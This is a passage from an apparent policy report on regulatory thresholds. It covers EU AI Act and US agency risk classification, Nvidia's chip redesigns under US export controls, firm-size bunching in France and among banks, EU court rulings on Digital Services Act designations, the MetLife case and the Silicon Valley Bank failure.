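Agencies also decided that 110 uses were not high-impact even though they belonged to categories that OMB presumes are. Valerie Wirtschafter of Brookings told FedScoop that the principal-basis test was "extremely narrow". Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden policy, said the test can be very hard to apply because AI usually informs a person who then decides. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether AI is part of the decision process at all. But that test would bring many more uses under the heavier duties.

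Agencies vary widely in how many AI uses they mark as high-impact. FedScoop found that the Department of Health and Human Services marked two of its nearly 450 uses that way. The Department of Veterans Affairs, which lists fewer uses in total, had 90 high-impact uses in operation. Their work differs, but both run large health programmes, so some of the gap probably comes from how officials interpret the test.

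Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply with the heavier duties or stop the high-impact uses. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that around that date the Department of Energy relabelled its two deployed high-impact uses, both Microsoft Copilot products, as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. The agencies made these decisions themselves, and the relabelling removed the duties. The new labels may well be correct, since an office assistant rarely determines anyone's rights. Still, the appliedAI researchers had expected companies in doubt to choose the stricter tier, and these agencies moved to the lighter one.

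### The cost of finding out

A narrow trigger saves work only if those outside it can tell cheaply that they are outside. Let D be the cost of complying with the duties for one system and s the share of systems that have them. Companies outside the trigger spend as much in total on checking as those inside spend on complying when each check costs

D × s ÷ (1 − s)

A 2021 study for the Commission, quoted by the appliedAI Institute, estimated that a company with 50 employees would pay €216,000 to €319,000 in the first year for one high-risk product. A narrower trigger lowers the break-even cost of a check. Using the lower estimate, that cost is €24,000 if 10% of systems are high-risk and about €2,200 if 1% are.

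Few checks will cost €24,000, and many will cost almost nothing. A company that sells marketing software can usually see that it is outside the high-risk tier. The expensive checks are for products such as financial software and machine monitoring, where the 2023 studies found the most doubt about classification. So more companies need expert advice under a use trigger than under a compute threshold, just to learn that they have no duties.

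The median startup in each tier of the institute's study had raised between €1.4 million and €2.4 million in total. If such a company's system were wrongly classified as high-risk, one year of needless compliance could use up roughly a tenth to a fifth of that money.

### Whether guidance and examples would help

Defenders of the Act can reply that the law is new and that guidance will remove much of the doubt. The company study gives this some support. Employees opened the definitions and examples more often than any other help, and the links to the legal text were the least useful. Only 9% looked up the expert's contact details, but in the follow-up survey employees rated having an expert available very highly. Schnitzer and colleagues recommend an official catalogue of classified systems with the reasons for each decision.

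Unofficial catalogues already exist, but they go out of date. appliedAI Institute for Europe's *Risk Classification Database* contains examples classified in 2023, before the exemption in Article 6(3) applied. There is also little evidence that examples make people more accurate. Schnitzer and colleagues gave everyone the same help, so they had no comparison group. Hauer and colleagues' raters did not become more consistent with practice, but they had no official answers to learn from. A better test would give two groups the same products to classify and show official examples to only one group.

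Predictive maintenance was among the unresolved cases in 2023 and is still hard to classify. The 2026 startup study suggests that it may be low-risk for factory machines and high-risk for wind turbines. In July 2026, after reading the Commission's draft guidelines, DIHK wrote that it was still unclear when such software starts to perform a safety function. The Digital Omnibus's narrower definition of a safety component appeared a few days later, but companies must still judge whether a failure of their software would endanger someone. Guidance will probably settle how common products are classified and leave many of these harder cases to experts.

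DIHK's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) also asks for checklists, a self-assessment template and examples of systems that are not high-risk. These would make it easier for companies to check their systems. Its other requests would do less to reduce doubt. DIHK wants the high-risk tier to leave out most tools "under meaningful human oversight", which would give companies another vague phrase to interpret. It also wants authorities to punish only deliberate misrepresentation, which would protect companies that make honest mistakes but give companies less reason to check carefully.

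Regulators could also build a catalogue from decisions that organisations already have to make. When an American agency decides that a use in a category presumed to be high-impact is not high-impact, OMB requires it to publish a summary of the decision and the justification. Those summaries could provide real borderline examples if agencies write them in enough detail. The EU's register of exempted systems could have done the same, but the Omnibus removed the providers' reasons from the form.

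## How companies have behaved near a threshold

Most companies in the classification studies wanted to know whether a law's duties applied to them. Other companies know where a threshold is and would gain a lot by staying outside it. The fullest public record of how such companies behave comes from American controls on AI chips, because chip designers publish their products' specifications and BIS has changed its thresholds several times since 2022.

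### A limit on links, and chips with slower links

Training a large model takes many chips that constantly exchange results, so the speed of the links between them matters as well as the speed of each chip. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (October 2022) set thresholds for both. Exporting a chip to China required a licence if the chip could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second (GB/s) or more and scored at least 4,800 on a measure of processing performance. Nvidia's A100, then widely used for training, met both conditions, as did its newer H100.

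In November 2022, a month after the rule, Nvidia announced the A800 for Chinese customers. It had the same processing performance as the A100, but its links ran at 400 GB/s instead of 600. The H800, a similarly modified version of the H100, followed in March 2023. Nvidia had some warning of the rule, since the government had told it in August 2022 that the A100 and H100 needed licences for China. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the modified chips as legal products that Nvidia designed to stay below the link limit, which makes them a case of avoidance rather than evasion.

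Like the final version of SB 1047, the rule joined its conditions with "and", so a chip that didn't meet both was exempt. Nvidia reduced the link speed and kept the full processing performance. The slower links didn't stop buyers from training strong models. DeepSeek trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s in under two months.

### Processing performance and density

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) dropped the link test and based the control on two other measures. It explained in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) that some chips outside the 2022 limits could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

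The first measure, total processing performance, is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works with. The A100 can do 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

312 × 16 = 4,992

Multiplying by the bit length makes scores comparable across number formats. The A100 does twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit numbers, so its score is 4,992 for both. If a chip's scores differ between formats, the highest counts.

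Performance density is that score divided by the area of the chip's processing circuits in square millimetres. Memory stacked beside the processor doesn't count towards the area, and neither do circuits made with older types of transistor. The A100's area is 826 square millimetres:

4,992 ÷ 826 ≈ 6.04

Under the 2023 rule, a data-centre chip needed a regular licence for China if it scored at least 4,800, or at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92. The A100 exceeds the 4,800 limit by 4% and the density limit by 2%, so BIS probably set both with that chip in mind.

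BIS added density to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones of equal combined power. A score limit of 1,600 alone would have done that, but CSET points out that it would also have covered discontinued data-centre chips and ordinary gaming chips. Density separates new designs from old ones. A modern 280-square-millimetre chip that scores 1,700 has a density of 6.1 and needs a licence, while an old 800-square-millimetre chip with the same score has a density of 2.1 and doesn't.

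For some data-centre chips just below these limits, exporters had to notify BIS 25 days before shipping to China and could go ahead if it didn't object. The notice requirement began at a score of 2,400 for chips with a density of at least 1.6, and at 1,600 for those with a density of at least 3.2. Gaming chips that scored below 4,800 were exempt, and those above it needed only this notice. Nvidia's RTX 4090 gaming card scores about 5,300. Within about two months Nvidia had a version for China, the RTX 4090 D, that scores about 4,700.

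| Nvidia chip | Processing performance | Density | Link speed (GB/s) | Licence for China under the 2022 rule | Under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | Yes | Yes |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H100 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | Yes | Yes |
| H800 | About 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | No | Yes |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | Not yet on sale | No, until the notice of April 2025 |

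### The H20 and a notice about one chip

News of the H20 emerged within weeks of the 2023 rule. The chip was an H100 with most of its processing capacity disabled. It scored 2,368, 1.3% below the threshold for the notice requirement, and its density of 2.9 was also below the density limit. Bloomberg's *Nvidia Sees $5.5 Billion Hit From Trump China Curbs* (2025) describes the H20 as part of a product line that Nvidia explicitly designed to comply with the earlier rules.

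Because BIS had dropped the link test, Nvidia could give the H20 links of 900 GB/s, faster than those of the A100. The H20's memory was also faster than the H100's. Memory speed often limits how quickly a chip can generate a model's answers, so the H20 was much better at running models than its processing score suggests. This strength became more important as developers began to use more compute to generate answers.

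In December 2023 Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned chip companies that if they redesigned a chip to get around the export-control threshold and it could still be used for AI, "I'm going to control it the very next day." Nvidia's H20 was such a chip, and the government did not restrict its export until sixteen months later, in April 2025, under a new administration.

On 9 April 2025, the US government told Nvidia that the H20 now needed a licence for export to China. According to Nvidia's securities filing, the requirement also covered any other chip that matched the H20's memory speed, link speed or a combination of the two. The government said it was addressing the risk that the chips would end up in a Chinese supercomputer. The notice therefore restored a test of link speed, with the H20 as the standard.

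Nvidia (2025) recorded a $4.5 billion charge for H20 stock and purchase commitments that it no longer expected to use. It had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter, about a tenth of its revenue. AMD, which also now needed a licence to sell its MI308 chip in China, warned of charges of up to $800 million.

A designer that expects such a notice has less reason to build for the threshold, as the cost-jump model predicts. But Nvidia had followed the published limits and still lost billions of dollars when the government changed its position, and companies can't plan around published limits that they don't trust to last.

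The government changed its mind again in July 2025 and began issuing H20 licences, as Fortune (2025) reports. In August it announced a plan to take 15% of the proceeds from licensed sales. Nvidia told investors later that month that no regulation had put the 15% share into effect, and the company recorded no H20 revenue from China for the quarter. The chip needed a licence throughout. Under a licence requirement, officials can change which exports they allow without changing the trigger.

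### A limit drawn around existing products

The Bureau of Industry and Security used that discretion more formally in January 2026. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed how officials review applications to export certain chips to China, from a presumption of denial to a case-by-case decision, but left existing licence requirements in place. To qualify for case-by-case review, a chip must have a processing performance below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth (the speed at which it moves data to and from its main memory) below 6,500 GB/s.

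The rule gives Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X as examples. The H200 has a processing performance score of about 15,800 and a memory bandwidth of 4,800 GB/s. The MI325X has a bandwidth of 6,000 GB/s and a score of about 20,900, which is about 0.4% below the limit on processing performance. AMD had put the MI325X on sale more than a year earlier, so it can't have designed the chip for this rule. More likely, BIS chose a limit that would include it.

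The conditions also make it hard to design a new chip for this limit. A chip qualifies only if it was already on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Shipments to China can't exceed half the number the exporter ships to American customers, so an exporter couldn't ship any chip made only for China, like the H20. The exporter must explain any change to the chip's specifications since launch, and an independent American laboratory must test samples before export. Outsiders can check a chip far more easily than they can check how much compute went into a model.

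These conditions will soon be out of date, because no later product can qualify, even a slower one. They also had little effect on how many chips reached China in 2026. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress that exports of the H200 to China had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). The Chinese government was also limiting imports. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reported the first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent in August. Each company reportedly had American permission for up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China.

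Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's product family to China in its third quarter and then stopped shipping them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China had already been refusing most deliveries. Jacob Feldgoise, a Georgetown researcher quoted in the article, thinks the Chinese government would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on Nvidia's.

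### From selling chips to renting them

A Chinese company that couldn't import a chip could often rent one in another country. BIS knew this in 2023, when it extended the chip controls to 43 more countries and to Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries, and asked cloud companies for comments on further rules. It didn't adopt a general control on chips for rental until November 2026.

Under that control, Morrison Foerster explains, a data centre provides "significant" computing power if the chips it makes available to companies from China and other arms-embargoed countries have a combined processing performance above 12,000,000. About 760 H200s would reach that figure. The 2,048 H800s that DeepSeek used for V3 add up to about 32,000,000, so renting a similar cluster abroad would now far exceed the limit.

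At 40% of their peak speed, 758 H200s (just under the limit) would take a little over a year to perform 10^25 operations, the EU's threshold for systemic risk. A Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough computing power to train a model of that size, though slowly. Training a model with 10^26 operations would take more than ten years.

BIS anticipated that operators might divide a large service among several sites, so the rule counts data centres together if they share work and data as a single system. It also applies if an owner later switches its chips to serving these customers. Data centres that already serve them above the limit have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence. On the day the rule took effect, Morrison Foerster advised operators to check whether their sites count as linked and to consider whether to separate the computing power that serves these customers. By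 early December it was too soon to see what operators would do.

### How much each redesign gave up

Nvidia moved much faster than the government. It announced the A800 a month after the 2022 rule, and BIS took eleven months to respond. The H20 came to light within weeks of the 2023 rule, and the government took about seventeen months to restrict it. Chips sold in the meantime stayed in China. In the 2023 rule, BIS defended its practice of acting without long notice by arguing that a six-month delay would have let Chinese buyers stockpile parts for supercomputers. Because BIS responded slowly to the redesigned chips, buyers had more than six months to stockpile them.

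Still, BIS never had to go back to Congress. These chips were all already subject to the EAR, so the agency could change the technical limits, single out one chip or regulate rentals under its existing powers. The wide scope was only part of the reason, since the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 also exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule and take comments first.

The redesigns also differed in how much performance they lost. For the A800, Nvidia cut the A100's link speed by a third but left its processing performance unchanged. The H20 has only about 15% of the H100's processing performance, so it is far worse for training. The 2023 rule therefore limited training much more than the earlier rule did, even though Nvidia designed a chip that stayed under its limits. Heim and Koessler's argument that staying under a threshold weakens a model applies to the H20 but mostly not to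 the A800, because processing performance was a better proxy for training ability than link speed.

The improved 2023 rule was more complicated. In 2022 exporters needed only two figures from a chip's specifications. A year later they needed a performance score, the chip's area, which designers don't always publish, and a judgement about whether the chip was designed or marketed for data centres. CSET examined more than 100 chips and couldn't find the area of some of them. It also found that the new test covered high-end gaming chips and slower data-centre chips, as well as the chips that developers need to train frontier models.

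### Firms with 49 employees

Few companies design chips, and each redesign was worth billions of dollars. Economists have also studied how large numbers of ordinary firms respond when a law imposes duties on those above a certain size.

In France, many labour laws apply once a firm has 50 employees. It must then set up a works council and a health and safety committee, share profits with staff and follow a more demanding procedure for collective dismissals. *Firm Size Distortions and the Productivity Distribution* (Garicano, Lelarge and Van Reenen, 2016) used records of French firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that more than twice as many had 49 employees as had 50.

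To estimate what the duties cost, they built a model in which better managers run larger firms, and calculated how heavy a burden at 50 employees would produce the pattern in the data. They found that it was equivalent to a 2.3% tax on labour. They estimated the loss to the economy at 3.4% of GDP, assuming that French wages adjust only partly, or 1.3% if wages could fall freely. Most firms are far from 50 employees in size, but the rule also affects them through wages and employment.

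Other French evidence shows smaller effects. Ceci-Renaud and Chevalier (2010), in *L'impact des seuils de 10, 20 et 50 salariés sur la taille des entreprises françaises*, estimated that without the thresholds at 10, 20 and 50 employees, the share of firms with fewer than 10 would fall by only 0.4 percentage points. They also found that the breaks at the thresholds were much clearer in tax records than in payroll records, which suggests that some firms at 49 had counted or reported their staff differently instead of hiring fewer people. Developers could do the same with compute, since they choose how to estimate their totals.

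The Dodd-Frank Act, passed in 2010 after the financial crisis, increased supervision for American banks with more than $10 billion in assets and again for those with more than $50 billion. *Watch What They Do, Not What They Say* (Alvero, Ando and Xiao, 2023) inferred the cost of these rules from how many more banks were just below each threshold than a model predicts there would be without the thresholds. The cost was substantial, but significantly lower than banks' own estimates. This matters for AI laws because legislators often have little except the industry's own figures when they estimate how much a duty will cost.

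The French study and the American bank study measure how firms responded to a threshold, not whether the duties were worth having. Firms cluster just below a threshold when complying with the duties would cost more than they want to pay, and this can happen with a good safety rule as well as a pointless one.

### When employers decide whether a law covers them

A company that gets to judge whether a law's duties apply to it can avoid them without changing its product or its size. New York City's Local Law 144 gives employers a lot of that discretion. Since July 2023, the law has required employers that use an automated tool for hiring or promotion to have it independently audited for race and sex bias every year, publish the results and tell applicants about the tool.

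The law's opening definition is wide and includes tools based on machine learning, statistical modelling or data analytics. The duties apply only if the tool "substantially" assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer whose recruiters look at a software ranking alongside a CV and an interview may therefore have no duties. Outsiders usually can't tell how much weight the recruiters gave the ranking.

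For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 students check the websites and job advertisements of 391 employers. Only 18 had published an audit, and 13 had posted the notice for applicants. Some of the other 95% may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that the law didn't cover theirs. Finding no audit therefore doesn't show whether an employer is violating the law or is outside it, which is the problem the paper's title refers to.

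Nearly all the published audits reported impact ratios above 0.8. The ratio divides a group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group, and American employment lawyers commonly treat a figure below 0.8 as a warning sign. Most tools may be fair by this measure, but employers with worse results also had a reason to decide that the law didn't apply to them or to stop using the tool. The study can't separate these explanations.

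The New York State Comptroller's December 2025 audit, *Enforcement of Local Law 144*, found at least 17 possible violations among 32 companies where the city's consumer protection department had found only one. The auditors also reported that the city's helpline had misdirected three-quarters of their test calls about automated hiring tools. The department depended largely on complaints, but an applicant who never learns that software ranked her is unlikely to complain.

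These findings suggest that a trigger based on a company's own judgement is weaker than one based on a published number. Nvidia had to redesign a chip to stay outside the export controls, and anyone could read the chip's specifications. An employer in New York can stay outside the law by deciding that its recruiters rely on their own judgement, and it doesn't have to tell anyone. A company that exempts itself under Article 6(3) of the AI Act must at least register the decision.

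### Whether AI developers have stopped short

No AI developer is publicly known to have deliberately kept a model below a compute threshold. This is only weak evidence that none has, because a developer would have little reason to announce it and outsiders would have trouble detecting it.

The French study worked because its data covered a huge number of firms and gave a headcount for each. Epoch AI's mid-2025 list had only 33 models above 10^25 FLOP, and many of its estimates were so rough that a model listed at 9 × 10^24 could easily have used 2 × 10^25. Such rough estimates would hide a cluster of models just below the threshold.

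Even a reliable compute figure wouldn't show why a company used that amount. DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about a third of the compute set as the EU threshold, but DeepSeek had limited access to chips and a design that saved compute. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had trained GPT-5 with less compute than its predecessor, GPT-4.5. It gave a commercial explanation, which was that extra training in reasoning improved models more at the time than a larger initial training run did. A regulator that saw only the fall in compute might have suspected OpenAI of trying to avoid a threshold.

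Developers also have much less to gain than Nvidia did. In most cases, Nvidia could not sell a data-centre chip above the limits in China, while the H20 brought in $4.6 billion in a single quarter. A developer can still release a model above 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP, but it takes on evaluations, reports and security work. In the cost-jump model, a developer gains from staying below the threshold only if it had planned to train just above it. Laws that require approval before release, as the MONITOR Act would, could make model developers behave more like chip designers.

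Companies have also had little time to start avoiding the thresholds. SB 53 took effect in January 2026, and the Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's model duties only since August. The Commission is in the best position to look for avoidance, because the technical documentation the Act requires for most general-purpose models includes training compute. If the AI Office requested that figure from every provider with a model near the 10^25 threshold, it could see whether an unusual number of models had stopped just below it.

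## Court rulings on designated companies, and a bank that failed below the line

No court challenge to a compute threshold had come to light in Europe or the United States by early December 2026. xAI sued California in December 2025 over a law requiring disclosure about training data, but that law has no compute threshold. Courts have ruled on older laws that cover many companies and put their heaviest duties on a few. American banking also has a well-documented case of a bank that failed while below the threshold for heavier duties.

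### Forty-five million users

The EU's Digital Services Act applies to all online intermediaries, from internet providers to social networks. Its duties increase in steps, and the heaviest apply to "very large" platforms and search engines. The European Commission must designate a platform as very large once it averages at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. In December 2025, the Commission's list had 22 platforms and two search engines.

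A designated company must assess and reduce the risks its service poses to society, pay for an independent audit, keep a public archive of its advertisements, give researchers access to data and pay the Commission an annual fee. According to *Digital Services Act* (Peers, 2026), the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine in August 2026. ChatGPT has these duties because of how many people use it, regardless of how much compute went into its models.

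### Zalando and the count

In April 2023 the Commission designated the fashion retailer Zalando, which had more than 83 million monthly users. Zalando sells its own stock alongside goods from outside sellers, and only the business with outside sellers is an online platform under the Act. The company argued that this business had only about 30 million users, which it estimated from the outside sellers' share of sales by value.

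The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, rejected Zalando's challenge in September 2025. A user counts toward the threshold if she was exposed to information from an outside seller, even if she bought nothing. The Court of Justice of the European Union's *The General Court dismisses Zalando's appeal* (2025) explains that when Zalando and an outside seller offered the same product, shoppers saw a single page and learned who was selling it only after choosing a size. Zalando couldn't tell which visitors had seen outside sellers' information, so the Commission could count every visitor. To get below the threshold, Zalando would have had to show that more than 38 million of its visitors had seen no such information.

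Zalando also argued that the counting rules were too uncertain to be lawful. The Act allows the Commission to set a method by delegated act, but the Commission hadn't, and each company chose its own. Many platforms ignored very short visits, but the minimum length they counted ranged from 3 to 45 seconds, according to Mason Hayes & Curran's *EU General Court Issues Judgments on the Digital Services Act*. Zalando complained that some platforms had reported all visitors and others only logged-in customers, and asked how the Commission could then treat them equally.

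According to A&L Goodbody's *Zalando v Commission* (2025), the court answered that a law must be clear but need not remove all doubt. It said each company has to choose a reliable method of counting users that doesn't undercount, and that if Zalando's rivals had undercounted, the fault was theirs and not the Act's. This doesn't fully answer the complaint, because a rival that undercounts stays outside the heaviest duties until somebody notices. Mason Hayes & Curran add that the court did not criticise platforms for publishing only that they had fewer than 45 million users.

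Courts are unlikely to be sympathetic if AI developers argue that a compute threshold is hard to apply. Under the court's reasoning, a developer that couldn't separate the compute for its model from the compute for failed experiments might have to count both. However, the Commission's guidelines specify which compute to include, so developers have more guidance than Zalando had.

### Amazon and the threshold itself

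Amazon accepted that it had more than 45 million users but argued that the threshold was unlawful. According to the General Court's judgment in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025), Amazon claimed unequal treatment on two grounds. The Act treated marketplaces like social networks, although Amazon thought the two created different risks. It also treated Amazon differently from smaller marketplaces, where Amazon said dangerous and counterfeit goods were more common. A platform could also reach much of the population of one small country and stay below the threshold.

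The court dismissed Amazon's case in November 2025. Legislators have wide discretion over complex economic and social choices, so a distinction breaches equal treatment only if it is "arbitrary or manifestly inappropriate" for the law's aim. This law aimed to limit harm across the EU, and a marketplace with 45 million users can expose a large part of the population to illegal goods. Amazon's record of checking its listings made no difference, because a site that size could still expose many people in future. The Commission reasons similarly about AI when it refuses to accept a developer's safeguards as a rebuttal.

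Amazon also said that legislators could have used qualitative criteria, or let companies rebut a presumption. It argued that the extra work would have been modest because so few platforms were involved. The court replied that assessing each platform would have delayed the duties and used up resources the Commission needed for supervision. It added that the existence of a less restrictive alternative was not enough to make the law invalid.

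A threshold can meet this low standard even if some companies above it are safe and some below it are dangerous. The court also didn't have to address the strongest argument that the threshold is arbitrary, which is that it treats a marketplace with 46 million users differently from one with 44 million. Zalando was far above the threshold on the Commission's count, and Amazon objected to the whole scheme.

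A compute threshold would be somewhat harder to defend. A platform's reach is part of the harm the Digital Services Act is meant to limit, because more users means more people exposed. Compute is less directly tied to harm, and a developer could point to DeepSeek-V3 as a strong model below the EU's threshold. But the AI Act lets developers contest their classification and lets regulators designate models below the threshold, so a court would probably find it less rigid than the law Amazon challenged.

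### Appeals, and how an AI case might start

Both companies have appealed to the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court. Zalando filed on 13 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Zalando filed appeal before Court of Justice of the European Union*. Its six grounds include claims that the judges wrongly presumed users' exposure and reversed the burden of proof (MLex, *Zalando appeal of platform classification published in EU Official Journal*, 2026). Tar (2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February, in *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations*. No judgment in either appeal had been found by early December 2026.

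The Commission appealed in the Amazon case too, although it had won. It says that the General Court should not have let Amazon challenge certain provisions of the Digital Services Act while contesting its designation, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). This could affect AI developers, because a company usually has to wait for a decision addressed to it before it can challenge the EU law behind that decision. A developer would therefore probably contest the 10^25 threshold when the Commission designated its model or rejected its rebuttal. If the Commission wins its appeal, the developer might be able to challenge the threshold but not the duties that follow from it.

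Another pending case may settle how strong a rebuttal has to be. The Digital Markets Act, a related EU law, presumes that a company is a "gatekeeper" if it meets three numerical tests. ByteDance, TikTok's owner, tried to rebut that presumption and lost in the General Court. On 15 October 2026 an Advocate General, who advises the Court of Justice, proposed dismissing its appeal. Schrepel (2026), in *The DMA's first opinion, and the case law it walked past*, explains that the adviser would require a "high degree of plausibility". This standard falls between the doubts that ByteDance wanted to be enough and the near certainty that the Act's wording seemed to require. The opinion isn't binding, but the AI Act also allows rebuttal only "exceptionally", so a developer above 10^25 FLOP might well face the same standard.

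### Meta, TikTok and the counting method

The annual fees that designated companies pay depend partly on their user numbers. Because the companies' own counts weren't comparable, the Commission estimated every company's user numbers by a single method, using data from two analytics firms. It attached the method to each company's fee decision. Meta and TikTok sued, and on 10 September 2025 the General Court annulled their fee decisions for 2023.

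In *TikTok Technology Ltd v European Commission* (2025), the General Court did not object to the Commission using a single counting method, but ruled that the Commission was wrong to adopt it in individual decisions. The Act required a delegated act, which involves consulting national experts and gives the Parliament and Council a chance to object. The Commission argued that it might have to update the method every year. The court rejected this argument because the Act already allows for counting methods to change with technology and markets.

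TikTok and Meta won but still owed a fee, so the court kept the fee decisions in effect for up to 12 months after its judgments become final. Both judgments were under appeal in March 2026, when the European Commission listed nine other pending cases about the fees.

The Commission's rules for counting training compute are in guidelines, although the AI Act lets it set measurement methods by delegated act. A developer who objected to them would be in a weaker position than TikTok, because the AI Act permits a delegated act but doesn't require one. The Digital Services Act required one for the fee method that TikTok challenged. It only permitted one for designation, and the lack of one hadn't helped Zalando a week earlier. If the Commission enforced its guidelines as though they were binding, however, a developer could make much the same argument as TikTok.

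### MetLife and designation case by case

The Dodd-Frank Act created the Financial Stability Oversight Council, a group of American regulators. The Council can place a nonbank financial company under Federal Reserve supervision if the company's distress could threaten the country's financial stability. It used numerical thresholds only to choose which companies to examine further. A company met this test if it had at least $50 billion in assets and crossed one of five other thresholds, such as one for debt. In December 2014, after more than a year of review, the Council designated the insurer MetLife for supervision.

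MetLife sued. On 30 March 2016 Judge Rosemary Collyer of the federal district court in Washington struck down the designation in *MetLife v. Financial Stability Oversight Council*, for three main reasons:

- The Council's guidance promised to assess how vulnerable a company was to distress. With MetLife it assumed distress and looked only at the consequences, without admitting that it had changed its approach.
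- The guidance defined a threat as something severe enough to do significant damage to the wider economy. The Council described how MetLife's losses might spread but never estimated them.
- The Council refused to consider what designation would cost MetLife. Collyer relied on *Michigan v. EPA*, a 2015 case in which the Supreme Court required an agency to consider cost before deciding that regulation was "appropriate". She added that a large enough cost could itself make an insurer more likely to fail.

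The government appealed but dropped the case in January 2018, so no higher court reviewed her reasoning and other judges don't have to follow it. In 2019 the Council changed its guidance to require an assessment of likelihood and a cost-benefit analysis, then removed both requirements in 2023.

Under the ruling, an agency that designates companies one at a time must follow its published criteria or explain why it has changed them. It must also connect the facts about the company to the harm it fears. An AI regulator would find that difficult. The Council could at least read MetLife's accounts and work out who would lose money if the company failed. A regulator that wanted to designate a model below a compute threshold would have test results that experts dispute and few past disasters to compare them with. Congress could make designation easier by stating that the agency need not estimate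 likelihood or weigh cost.

BIS has much more freedom. The Export Control Reform Act exempts its decisions from the usual statute on judicial review, so companies can challenge them mainly on constitutional grounds. Nvidia could not have brought a case like MetLife's when BIS told it that the H20 needed a licence.

Zalando and Amazon lost their challenges to designations based on a numerical threshold, while MetLife won its challenge to a designation based on a judgement about the company itself. The cases come from different legal systems, and the US Financial Stability Oversight Council, which designated MetLife, had made avoidable mistakes. Still, a regulator that applies a numerical threshold has much less to justify in court.

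### Silicon Valley Bank

In May 2018 Congress raised the Dodd-Frank Act's threshold for stricter supervision from $50 billion in assets to $250 billion, which promised relief to about two dozen bank holding companies. But Congress let the Federal Reserve apply any of the stricter standards to companies above $100 billion. The Fed used that power lightly, and in 2019 it created an undemanding tier for most companies between $100 billion and $250 billion.

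Silicon Valley Bank's parent company grew from about $71 billion in assets at the end of 2019 to about $211 billion two years later. The bank's customers were mostly technology companies and their investors. It put much of their money into long-term bonds, which lost value when interest rates rose. At the end of 2022 the bank held about $209 billion in assets. On 8 March 2023 it announced a large loss on bond sales. Customers withdrew $42 billion the next day, about a quarter of its deposits, and regulators closed the bank on 10 March. On 12 March the government protected all its depositors, using an exception meant for threats to the whole financial system.

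On 28 April 2023, Michael Barr, then the Fed's vice chair for supervision, published a review that divided the blame for the failure three ways.

| Blamed on | What the review found |
|---|---|
| Managers and directors | They failed to manage the risks from interest rates and withdrawals. When a model showed the bank over its own risk limit, they changed the model's assumptions. |
| Supervisors | They underestimated the bank's weaknesses as it grew and were slow to make it fix the ones they found. It had 31 open warnings, about three times as many as similar banks. |
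| Framework | The changes after 2018 lowered standards and made the rules more complex. A shift in policy also made supervisors less assertive. |

Under the earlier rules, the bank would have needed more cash and easily sold assets to cover withdrawals. The review estimated that it would have been about 9% short of that requirement in December 2022 and 17% short in February 2023, shortfalls that might have forced it to act sooner. Under the newer rules, its first stress test by the Fed wasn't due until 2024. But the review acknowledged that stricter requirements might not have prevented the failure. Michelle Bowman, another Fed governor, objected in June 2023 that the review was the work of one board member and that the others hadn't reviewed it before publication.

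The case is therefore weaker evidence against the $250 billion threshold than it looks, because supervisors already knew about many of the bank's problems and had the power to act on them. It is better evidence that total assets were a poor proxy for risk. About 94% of the bank's deposits were above the insurance limit, so customers had a reason to withdraw nearly all the money at the first sign of trouble. A bank of the same size with mostly insured deposits would have been much safer.

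Two other banks that failed that spring, Signature and First Republic, had no holding company. Most of the stricter standards apply only to holding companies, so those standards would not have covered either bank wherever Congress had set the threshold.

The Fed's unused authority over companies above $100 billion resembles the Commission's power to designate models below 10^25 FLOP. In both cases the law lets a regulator cover what the threshold misses, but somebody has to notice the danger and be willing to act. This matters more when duties are phased in. Silicon Valley Bank tripled in size faster than its new duties took effect, and an AI developer can grow faster still. SB 53's revenue test has a similar lag because it uses the previous year's revenue.

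Regulators can also observe banks and platforms more easily than AI models. Banks report their assets every quarter, and online platforms count their users for business reasons. Both numbers usually change gradually, whereas a model's capability can jump without an increase in compute, and the jump may go unnoticed until someone tests the model. The Fed had examiners assigned to Silicon Valley Bank well before it failed, but California has none at an AI developer that stays below 10^26 FLOP.
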